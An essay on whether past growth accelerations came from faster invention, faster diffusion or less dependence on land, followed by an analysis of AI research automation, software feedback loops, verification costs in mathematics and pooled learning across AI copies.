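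If people who understand a technique run out of improvements more slowly, understanding lowers β in the idea production function. With λ at 1 and research effort growing at n = 0.5% a year, a fall in β from 2.5 to 0.25 would raise long-run growth, λn/β, from 0.2% to 2% a year. A change in δ or θ would not affect the long-run growth rate.

The theory also depends on knowledge access costs, which are the effort and expense for an inventor or user to find and understand what others already know. Mokyr argues that these costs fell as scholars surveyed craftsmen's methods, published their findings openly and developed a common technical vocabulary.

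This part of the theory doesn't fit neatly into either explanation of growth. A clockmaker reading about somebody else's pump is an example of diffusion, but if the clockmaker then designs a better pump, easier access to knowledge has increased the production of innovations. Hanson's specialist networks work in much the same way. The effect depends on who gains access, because a user who learns of the pump raises the average level of technology, while an inventor may improve on the best technology available.

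Many historians have doubted that science did much for the early industrial inventions, since very few came directly from the discoveries of people like Galileo or Newton. Mokyr answers that science mattered most after 1800, when it kept growth going, whereas earlier bursts, such as those in Renaissance Italy and seventeenth-century Holland, had faded. The theory is therefore better at explaining why growth lasted than why it began.

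The Enlightenment alone also doesn't explain why Britain came first, because France was its centre. Mokyr points to Britain's clockmakers, metalworkers and other skilled mechanics, whom Watt and Arkwright needed to turn their ideas into usable machines. He also thinks Parliament helped, because opposing interests could bargain there over new technology. In Danzig in 1579, by contrast, the city council reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned. Both factors affect how fast innovations are produced as well as how fast they spread, because mechanics improved machines as well as installing them, and killing an inventor discourages invention as well as preventing diffusion.

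### Measuring the cost of access

Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, estimated how much of Britain's lead over France came from easier access to knowledge. They used about 12,500 British patents from 1700 to 1849 and about 11,000 French ones from 1791 to 1844, sorted into 123 shared categories.

Inventors in one field often build on work in another, so the three economists needed a map of these connections. Patents at that time did not systematically cite earlier ones, so the economists looked at people who held several patents. For example, if inventors of pumps had often patented valves earlier, that would suggest that working on valves helps people invent pumps. When tested on modern American patents, the method closely reproduced the usual map based on citations.

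They then used a model in which, for each technology,

rate of innovation = ln(effective research) + ln(related knowledge) − ln(current level)

The last term represents how a technology gets harder to improve as it advances. Effective research is the time inventors have left after learning what they need to know. If learning takes 60% of a person's working time, 40% is left for inventing. Easier access to knowledge gives each inventor more time to invent and leads more people to become inventors.

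Nobody recorded how long inventors spent learning, so Rosenberger and colleagues inferred how easy access to knowledge was from patents. They used the number and quality of patents in each field to calculate how much effective research each country must have done, and then how easy access must have been for a population of that size to do so much. By this measure, access was easier in Britain in about 80% of fields, especially those related to metalworking and machine parts. France had the advantage in fields such as cooking, bedding and balloons. France also had twice as many potential inventors, and after allowing for this, Britain was ahead in only about half of the fields.

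Finally, a simulation compared two economies that began with the same technology but had the British and French access costs and populations. If the two exchanged nothing, Britain grew about one percentage point a year faster than France for two decades, and about 0.3 points faster after four. If they could use each other's technology and learn from each other's inventions, Britain's growth lead began at about half a point and fell to 0.1 points after three decades. Most of the reduction came from French producers using British technology. French inventors also learned something from British work, but the estimates show no benefit to British inventors from French work.

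British industrial output grew between 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points a year faster than French output from about 1815 to the 1860s. A lead of half a point would account for between 40% and 80% of that gap.

But this comparison mixes different dates. Rosenberger and colleagues place the start of the Industrial Revolution about thirty years before 1800, so by 1815 the simulated lead should already have fallen to about 0.1 points, only 8% to 17% of the actual lead. They regard this as a lower bound, because they model Britain as relying on French technology as much as France relied on British technology. Yet even if the countries exchanged nothing, the simulated lead at that stage would be only about 0.3 points. The rest must have other causes, such as the disruption of the French economy by revolution and war.

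A more serious problem is that the estimated access costs also reflect anything else that made British people invent more. The high wages in Allen's explanation, for example, would have led to more British patents and so lowered Britain's estimated access costs. As a check, Rosenberger and colleagues counted English and French publications that used technical terms from each field. Britain did tend to have lower access costs in fields with relatively more English publications, but this accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation between fields. The weak relationship is not surprising, because much practical knowledge was not in print, but it leaves a lot of room for other causes.

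The estimates are also averages for the first four decades of the nineteenth century. They help explain why Britain grew faster than France, but they can't show whether access became cheaper before growth jumped.

### Presses, encyclopedias and technical manuals

Some researchers have measured the effect of particular channels more directly. Economists had found no effect of printing on whole economies, so Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* compared cities. By 1500, about 200 of the more than 1,000 cities in the data had a press. Over the next century, these cities grew 60% faster than otherwise similar ones, although they had no advantage beforehand.

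Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects, which would make presses look more useful than they were. Dittmar therefore also used each city's distance from Mainz, where European printing began, as a check, and it supported the result. Cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier, and distance should have had little other effect on how fast a city grew.

The effect on annual growth is small. If a city would have grown by 30% in a century without a press, growing 60% faster means growing by 48%, which raises annual growth from 0.26% to 0.39%. Some of the gain may also have come from people moving from other cities, which would add nothing to the cities' combined population. City sizes also don't show whether books helped inventors to design machines or merchants to keep accounts.

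Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, studied subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century French reference work that described crafts and machines as well as philosophy. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster after France began to industrialize, but not before. Ordinary literacy did not predict growth. Data from the 1840s suggest that French firms in places with many subscribers were more productive in industries with innovative technology.

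This supports Mokyr's emphasis on a small, highly skilled group over average education. But subscribers chose to buy the books, so the subscriptions may mostly show where people with technical interests already lived. Much of the new technology in France came from Britain, so the study is at least partly about France catching up with Britain.

Japan provides a better test of access itself, because the new Meiji government deliberately changed what people could read by producing a large technical literature in Japanese after 1868. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, found that Japan then did better in industries that could benefit most from British patents, but only once Japanese readers had access to about as much technical knowledge as Germans had in 1870. Japan had opened to foreign trade in the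 1850s, so trade alone doesn't explain the timing. Elsewhere, the same shift towards these industries occurred only where people had access to written technical knowledge.

But the knowledge in these manuals already existed. They brought Japan closer to the technological frontier, which is strong evidence that access to knowledge matters for catching up but does little to explain why the frontier began to move faster in Europe.

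### The frontier and the countries behind it

Faster invention widens the gap between the best technology and typical technology, while faster spread narrows it. In the equation for a lagging average, typical practice settles at θ/(θ + g) of the frontier, where θ is one divided by the average adoption lag and g is the frontier's growth rate. With an average lag of 44 years, typical practice is 92% as productive as the frontier if the frontier grows at 0.2% a year, but only 53% as productive if it grows at 2%. Countries can therefore fall much further behind even if technology spreads no more slowly than before.

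Incomes roughly followed this pattern. Average income in Western countries was about 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820, and about 7.2 times in 2000.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) used data on 25 technologies in 132 countries to separate the adoption lag from depth of use, which is how much of a technology a country eventually uses relative to the size of its economy. Indonesia lagged Britain by 131 years in its use of steam and motor ships, while Vietnam lagged the United States by only 11 years in its use of personal computers. But the gap in depth of use was larger between Vietnam and the United States for computers than between Indonesia and Britain for ships.

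The figures below come from their fitted trends, so they describe typical technologies of each date.

| Year of invention | Adoption lag, Western countries | Adoption lag, other countries | Depth of use elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 39 years | 88 years | 68% |
| 1983 | 10 years | 14 years | 28% |

Comin and Mestieri Ferrer then simulated a Western and a non-Western economy. They assumed that growth at the frontier rose from 0.2% to 2% a year in 1765, the year they give for Watt's steam engine. With the measured changes in lags and depth of use, the income gap between the two economies grew 3.2-fold by 2000, about 80% of the actual increase. When they kept lags and depth at their early levels, the gap still grew 2.3-fold. Faster growth at the frontier was enough to produce much of the divergence because the other countries were so slow to adopt new technologies.

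The simulation also shows that a sudden change at the frontier can produce a gradual rise in growth. The Western economy took about a century to reach 2% growth, because new technologies had to arrive and then make up enough of output. Britain's slow acceleration therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change in the rate of invention.

We can also use the lags to estimate how much growth came from innovations spreading faster. If the frontier grew at 2% throughout, cutting the average lag from 39 years to 10 would raise typical Western practice from 56% of the frontier to 83%. Over 163 years, that would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. The gain would be larger if inventors build on average technology rather than the frontier. But Comin and Mestieri Ferrer assume the acceleration at the frontier without explaining it, so their results can't rule out that better communication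 among inventors caused it.

The long-run innovation dataset that Buera and colleagues built from Wikipedia allows a more direct comparison, because it separates innovations made in a country from those made by the world's leading innovator at the time. They examined how income per person changed in the decade after each kind became more common, allowing for the country's existing income and recent growth. Growth was more closely related to a country's own innovations before 1900 and to the leader's afterward. Between 1949 and 1999, for example, income per person rose about sixfold in China and elevenfold in Japan, though neither country produced many innovations per head.

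These are correlations, and the income data before 1800 are sparse. Still, we would expect this pattern if early industrial growth depended on invention at home and later growth more on adoption.

Around 1800, Britain produced about ten times as many innovations as the average innovating country. In the model that Buera and colleagues fitted to the data, better access to the world's ideas accounts for only a 1.35-fold lead.

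The records are therefore evidence against the idea that industrial growth began with faster spread between countries. They are consistent with Mokyr's and Hanson's idea of faster spread among experts, because faster spread within Britain alone would also have put it ahead of other countries.

### Less dependence on land

Another explanation is that growth sped up mainly because production came to depend less on land, rather than because innovations were produced or spread faster. In a farming economy, more workers and tools have to share roughly the same land, so each addition produces less than the last. Horses need pasture and charcoal furnaces need woodland, but a steam engine can run on coal from a mine that takes up very little land. Once production depends less on land, the economy can grow faster just by adding workers and machines.

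*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity because they rose when plague killed workers and fell when the population recovered, so the paper adjusts for these swings. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, and estimates growth of 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The falling importance of land, rather than faster productivity growth, explains much of the increase in output growth during the Industrial Revolution.

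A worked example shows how this is possible. If the amount of land is fixed,

growth of output = growth of productivity + (labour share × growth of labour) + (capital share × growth of capital)

The shares measure how strongly output responds to each input. Suppose productivity grows at 0.5% a year, the number of workers grows at 1.2%, and capital (machines and buildings) grows as fast as output. If the shares of land, labour and capital are 30%, 50% and 20%, output grows at about 1.4% a year. If the shares change to 10%, 60% and 30%, output grows at about 1.7%. Output per worker grows at 0.54% a year instead of 0.18%, three times as fast, although nobody has become better at inventing or copying.

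Total output grows only about a quarter faster in this example, because the number of workers grows at the same rate in both cases. The effect is larger if population responds to technology, as in Kremer's model. If land's share fell from a third to a tenth, a 1% improvement in technology would support about 10% more people at the same income, instead of 3%.

The exact estimates deserve some caution because they have changed between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes an early version in which productivity grew by 4% per decade between 1600 and 1810. In a 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues put growth at 3% per decade until 1760 and 6% after 1770. In all three versions, productivity growth was zero until about 1600 and later sped up. Growth began long before the steam engine, so using coal to escape the limits of land can explain the later acceleration better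 than the start of growth.

The explanation still requires both invention and diffusion. Someone had to invent the steam engine, and a single engine at one mine would have made little difference to the country's dependence on land. But it shows why a modest increase in the flow of innovations could raise output so much. The important change may have been in what the innovations did, rather than in how many there were or how fast they spread.

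### Evidence that would separate the three

The three explanations make different predictions about the British economy between about 1700 and 1850.

| Measurement | Faster spread | Faster invention | Less dependence on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best and typical producers in an industry | Narrows | Widens | No particular change |
| New techniques per inventor | Rises only if inventors gain from the spread | Rises, unless the cause is simply more inventors | Need not rise |
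| Land's share of income | No particular change | No particular change | Falls |

The evidence is best for the last row, where Bouscasse and colleagues' results support a fall in the importance of land. Counts of innovations also rose sharply from the eighteenth century, which supports the explanation that invention sped up, although counts alone don't show whether each inventor became more productive. The most useful missing measurement is the gap between producers in the same industry, which would require data on the output and costs of many individual farms, mills or mines over several decades. If the typical mill was catching up with the best one while output growth rose, diffusion would deserve more credit than comparisons between countries suggest.

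Even that would not settle whether inventors produced more because they could learn from others or because invention paid better. Either would move the frontier and widen the gap at first. The timing of publications could help distinguish the two. If easier access to knowledge was the cause, patents in a field should have increased after manuals and journals on it appeared, whether or not the inventions saved labour. If high wages were the cause, the increase should have been mostly in labour-saving inventions and should have come first where labour was most expensive. The comparison of fields by Rosenberger and colleagues is a step towards such a test, but it combines publications from as much as half a century at a time, so it can't show whether the books or the inventions came first.

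## AI as a way of producing innovations

Kremer's link between higher output and more inventors no longer holds in the richest countries, where research effort now depends on how many people a society can train. Training a scientist takes more than twenty years. AI could restore the link. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as it has computers for. If the copies can do a researcher's work, research effort (R in the idea production function) depends on the supply of hardware rather than trained people.

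The copies may also be cheap. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same small problems in AI research. An attempt cost $282 on average with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, about 32 times as much. But 32 copies of one model may all try much the same thing, which would keep λ below 1.

### The software feedback loop

A company can add AI researchers by buying more chips, or by improving its software so that each chip does more. The second method creates a feedback loop, because the AI researchers can work on the software themselves.

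In this section, A stands for the efficiency of AI software rather than for technology in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so A doubles when that requirement halves. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, so A doubled about every nine months.

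Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R = kA for some constant k. The idea production function gives

growth rate of A = δR^λ/A^β = δk^λ·A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. For growth to speed up, the additional research that each improvement makes possible has to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next one. Kremer's loop between people and technology has a condition of the same form.

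For example, suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Ten doublings take 7.5 years, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 15 years, so some physical limit must stop the process before then. If λ is 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and ten take 14 years. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, since three doublings take 2.8 years in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

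The condition is harder to meet while people still do part of the work, because R then rises less than proportionally with A. If R rises as A^s, with s below 1, the loop accelerates only if sλ is greater than β.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that if AI automates AI research, the loop could overcome diminishing returns (λ/β could be above 1). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

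Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated how strong the loop is now, with people still in it. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. By their calculation, the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers report, they estimated a rise of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. That makes sλ/β about 0.6, well short of the threshold. But the 9% is a rough average over a period in which the effect was growing, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them.

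### Computing power and experiments

The formula includes researchers as the only input to research. AI research also needs experiments, which use the same scarce chips, so a thousand additional AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run them. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them over time. This is a good answer for experiments of a fixed size, but it is weaker if the important discoveries come from ever larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on a growing supply of computing power.

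Even people who follow these companies closely disagree widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double. Anthropic's answer was roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40 times as fast. Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses about 5 times, and says that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. If progress rises as a power of researchers' speed, the exponents are 0.19 for Anthropic, 0.43 for Redwood and 0.33 for the AI Futures Project. These are rough estimates of λ when computing power is fixed, though somewhat too low for software alone, because part of overall progress comes from additional chips. If β is 0.3, the loop would fade with Anthropic's exponent and accelerate with the other two.

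AI could also ease the shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure this skill separately from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every participant, on a single chip with a limit of 40 hours. One typical problem, published as an example, is to choose web pages for training a small language model in nine languages. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each of the benchmark's eight problems, and the best human attempt set the standard.

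Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. One possible explanation is diminishing returns. A model that matches the expert in half the time has 20 hours left, but may achieve little more because the remaining improvements are harder.

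When Jaffe and Sherburn added the faster trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop became self-sustaining for most of the plausible range of assumptions. They call this a naive extrapolation. It requires AI to direct every experiment and no research money to go to people. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, it doesn't sustain itself at all.

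Of 540 final submissions by models, most adjusted a known method, combined several or changed part of one. None contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI inventors. Lewis and Laland's simulated groups also needed little invention from scratch.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

TasteVal measures skill on test problems, while Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of its real research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents,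 and grouped them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how people did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

"Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate measures who does the work, not how much faster or better the work has become. Some of the tasks that Claude leads may be ones nobody would have bothered with before. Claude rated its own contribution, so the rise since February is probably more informative than the exact level.

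METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more useful for judging the effect on speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

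A doubled pace does not show that the loop has passed its threshold, because progress jumps when AI first takes over part of the research even if λ is below β, and then slows again as improvements get harder. To show that the loop has passed its threshold, the pace would have to keep rising while computing power and staff stayed the same. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

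A small experiment compares two models more cleanly, but on only one task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This gain is relative to the older model, not to working without AI.

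### The slowest task sets the pace

Research consists of many tasks, and a project usually needs all of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links". He points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still had to decide what to calculate, even after computers made calculation almost free.

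A simple version of the argument assumes that the tasks in a project follow one another. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if AI is 10 times as fast | Whole project, if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
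| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Making AI a hundred times faster hardly changes the overall speed of research if AI does half the work, but makes a large difference if AI does all of it. If the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic took no time at all, and AI did nothing for the other 74%, research there would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the rest. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to programming. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, free and instant code can at most double their output.

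Weak links also affect the software feedback loop. As AI gets better at the tasks it already does, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the total time, and R stops rising with A. The loop can therefore accelerate, stall, and accelerate again once AI takes over another task.

Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti built a model in which weak links hold back the production of both goods and ideas. In the model, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They fitted it to past data and simulated the future. In slides on the model, Jones concludes that growth could "explode", but only slowly, because weak links hold it back until automation removes them. Weak links are why the large gains come late, and also why they are concentrated in the bottom rows of the table.

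The strength of this conclusion depends on how fast automation spreads to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model bases that speed on a period when each machine could do only a few things. A general AI system might take over many tasks in quick succession, so automation could spread faster than it did in the past. But some of the remaining tasks are physical, and an AI model that can design an experiment still needs a robot or a person to carry it out.

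If AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up experiments, the bottleneck should move to later stages of research, such as testing, and laboratories should build up a backlog of untested hypotheses. Science could still speed up, because a laboratory may run more experiments than before even as its backlog grows, and may choose better hypotheses to test from a longer list.

### Mathematics and the cost of checking

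The rate of discovery has risen most sharply in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

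The number of solved problems measures how quickly old questions get answered. It cannot show whether the new pace will last, because the problems that today's AI can solve may run out. It also doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2026 on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as the successful ones, each result still cost only about $1,000 to $11,000.

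The model produced no result for more than 90% of the problems, but this matters little when failures are easy to recognize. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The website Left to Solve uses the same method. It lists 57,410 open problems and invites anyone to set an AI agent to work on one. A program checks the proofs, so no mathematician has to read the failures. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because otherwise a correct Lean proof is of little use.

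Most inventors have no program that can check their candidates for them. Suppose an AI system designs 4,000 new varieties of wheat, of which 372 are better than the existing ones. Somebody has to plant all 4,000, or a good sample, and wait for the harvest. One harvest may not be enough, because a variety that does well in a wet year may fail in a dry one. New medicines take even longer to test, and a failed test can harm people. In these fields, checking would still limit the pace of innovation even if producing candidates cost nothing.

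TasteVal includes a small test of how much an easy check helps. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models, so the models had to judge their own progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times that of the human experts to 0.54 times, and an older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the scoring method. Still, a halving would be a large effect from a modest change, since even without the scoring method these problems were far easier to check than a new crop.

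AI might reduce the amount of checking needed by predicting how experiments will turn out, so that researchers need to run only the uncertain ones. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the problems. The models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the previous score will repeat and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. But these were AI experiments of a familiar kind, with earlier results to learn from. Predicting the yield of a new wheat would require collecting good data about soils, pests and weather.

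A mathematical result may also take a long time to become an innovation, meaning a useful technique. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results when they came out, but he expects that people who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical. Past mathematics supports him, but the delay means that the rate of proof and the rate of useful invention can differ for years.

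Mathematics also had the advantage that people had already chosen the problems. Inventors usually have to decide what is worth working on, and AI models seem weaker at this than at solving problems they are given. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing and about 77% expected from another human researcher.

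*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The agents were better at identifying a field's general directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. This kind of test counts an original proposal as a failure if nobody else thought of it, so it could miss the ideas that would matter most. Judging those ideas fairly would mean trying them out, which again requires the work of checking.

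## AI as a way of spreading innovations

After a new wheat variety passes its field trials, thousands of farmers still have to hear about it, obtain the seed and learn to grow it. AI could speed up this stage because one AI system can copy a skill from another, and because AI can advise people, do the work for them or help them understand new results. So far, skills have spread far more easily between machines than to firms or people.

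### Copying skills between machines

A trained AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, and each copy starts with all of the original's skills. Exact copying avoids the losses that occur among human learners in Henrich's model, but it also rules out their lucky improvements, so it spreads a skill without improving it unless the copies go on to learn different things.

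Hanson suggested something similar years before today's language models. In *A History Of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias, he named whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer simulations of particular human brains, as one candidate for a better way to share innovations. An employer could copy a mind that already had a skill instead of having it teach another mind.

Computers could already share programs perfectly, and the internet did not start a new growth mode. AI differs because it also lets people copy some of the skill needed to use those programs. A spreadsheet program spreads instantly, but every accountant still has to learn how to build a good financial model in it. An AI model has some of that skill, so copying the AI can replace part of the teaching.

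Machines can also pool what they learn from practice. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised the same task and sent their attempts to a shared training system. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the system searched for successful attempts, often by other robots, that had reached a similar situation. It then trained the shared model more heavily on the actions taken in those attempts and sent the improved model back to all the robots.

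One task was to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. The model succeeded in 79.2% of attempts before this training, 86.7% after training with 16 robots and 98.3% after training with 96. Going from 16 robots to 96 cut failures from 16 in 120 attempts to 2. The tests used robots that had not contributed to the training, so the skill transferred to new machines. With only eight robots, however, the model did worse than before training, possibly because the robots produced too few successes for it to learn from.

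Each robot practised for the same time whatever the size of the fleet, so larger fleets had more total experience. The experiment therefore can't show whether one robot could have learned as much by practising for longer. Pooling experience was also easy in this case because the robots were identical and all did the same job.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep learning lasting skills while it is in use. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that companies struggle to get humanlike work out of AI because it lacks this ability. A model that helps Patel write an essay picks up his preferences after a few paragraphs, then loses them when the session ends. Users can leave notes for the next session, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner play once and write advice for the next.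 No beginner could play well on the first attempt, however good the advice.

Patel then asked what would happen if AI could learn on the job as people do. Copies of one model would work in many jobs, and each would learn from its own work. If the developer merged these lessons, one model would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. Patel thinks this model could quickly become superintelligent without any further progress in algorithms, and calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a possible mechanism, suggested by Beren Millidge, in which specialised copies would bring their lessons back to a central model that would learn from them in batches.

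Pooling what copies of an AI learn is the closest AI equivalent of Hanson's explanation for past jumps. An innovation found by one copy would reach the others at the next update, perhaps within a day. Some of the gain would still come from producing innovations, such as when a copy finds a better way to keep accounts.

Together, the copies could learn a skill faster than a person even if each one learned less efficiently. A commenter on the December essay imagined an AI that needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, but has tens of thousands of copies gathering that experience. With 10,000 copies, the group would learn ten times as fast as a person. The commenter noted that this would not work for a skill such as winning a war, because an AI can't practise in a thousand separate wars.

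Computing power may be another limit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that improvement could be slow if learning from little experience takes a lot of computation. He roughly estimated that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that used both experience and computation as efficiently as a person would therefore become vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn that efficiently.

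Current agents mostly learn by keeping notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of models and agent software. The models' weights stayed fixed, but agents could carry notes and reusable procedures from one assignment to the next. Each of the 120 tasks consisted of five assignments from the same professional role, and an agent had to pass each one to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second attempt after a failure, the best system passed only 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

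These scores depend on how good the agents already were at the work, as well as on how much they learned. Improvement over time can also mislead, because an agent that gets better at a familiar task may only be recalling something from its original training (*Learn2Play Bench*, 2026).

Notes may also be more useful than the saxophone comparison suggests. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an AI can read far more notes than a student can and use tools that earlier copies built. An AI could also write a program for a robot that plays the saxophone. Mowshowitz thinks companies could transform a lot of work with existing models if they designed the work around what the models can do.

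### How much pooling would add

Patel himself doubts that the gains would keep growing with the number of copies. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, and the next thousand would learn less. The millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed.

The value of the millionth copy of an AI depends on how rare the important situations are. If each copy has a 1% chance of encountering a problem in a year, a thousand copies will almost certainly encounter it. If the chance is one in a million, a thousand copies have only a 0.1% chance, while a million copies have a 63% chance. Extra copies therefore add little in a job made up of common problems. They could add much more in medicine or aviation, where a rare problem can kill people.

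Another limit is that much of what people learn at work is local knowledge, which would help few others if it were merged into a shared model. One of Patel's own examples of why learning on the job matters is a biologist who has to recognize a type of cell on slides that her laboratory prepares in its own way. Employers most need continual learning in jobs that depend heavily on local knowledge, but those are also the jobs where other employers would gain least from pooling it.

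Companies may also refuse to let a shared model learn from their work. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel expects that replacing a model with months of experience at a company will be like replacing an experienced employee, so companies will try to avoid becoming that dependent on one developer. Developers may offer discounts to customers who let the model learn from them and withhold their best models from those who refuse. But a firm that has found a better way to do something has little reason to teach it to competitors through a shared model, so the most valuable lessons may be the hardest to pool.

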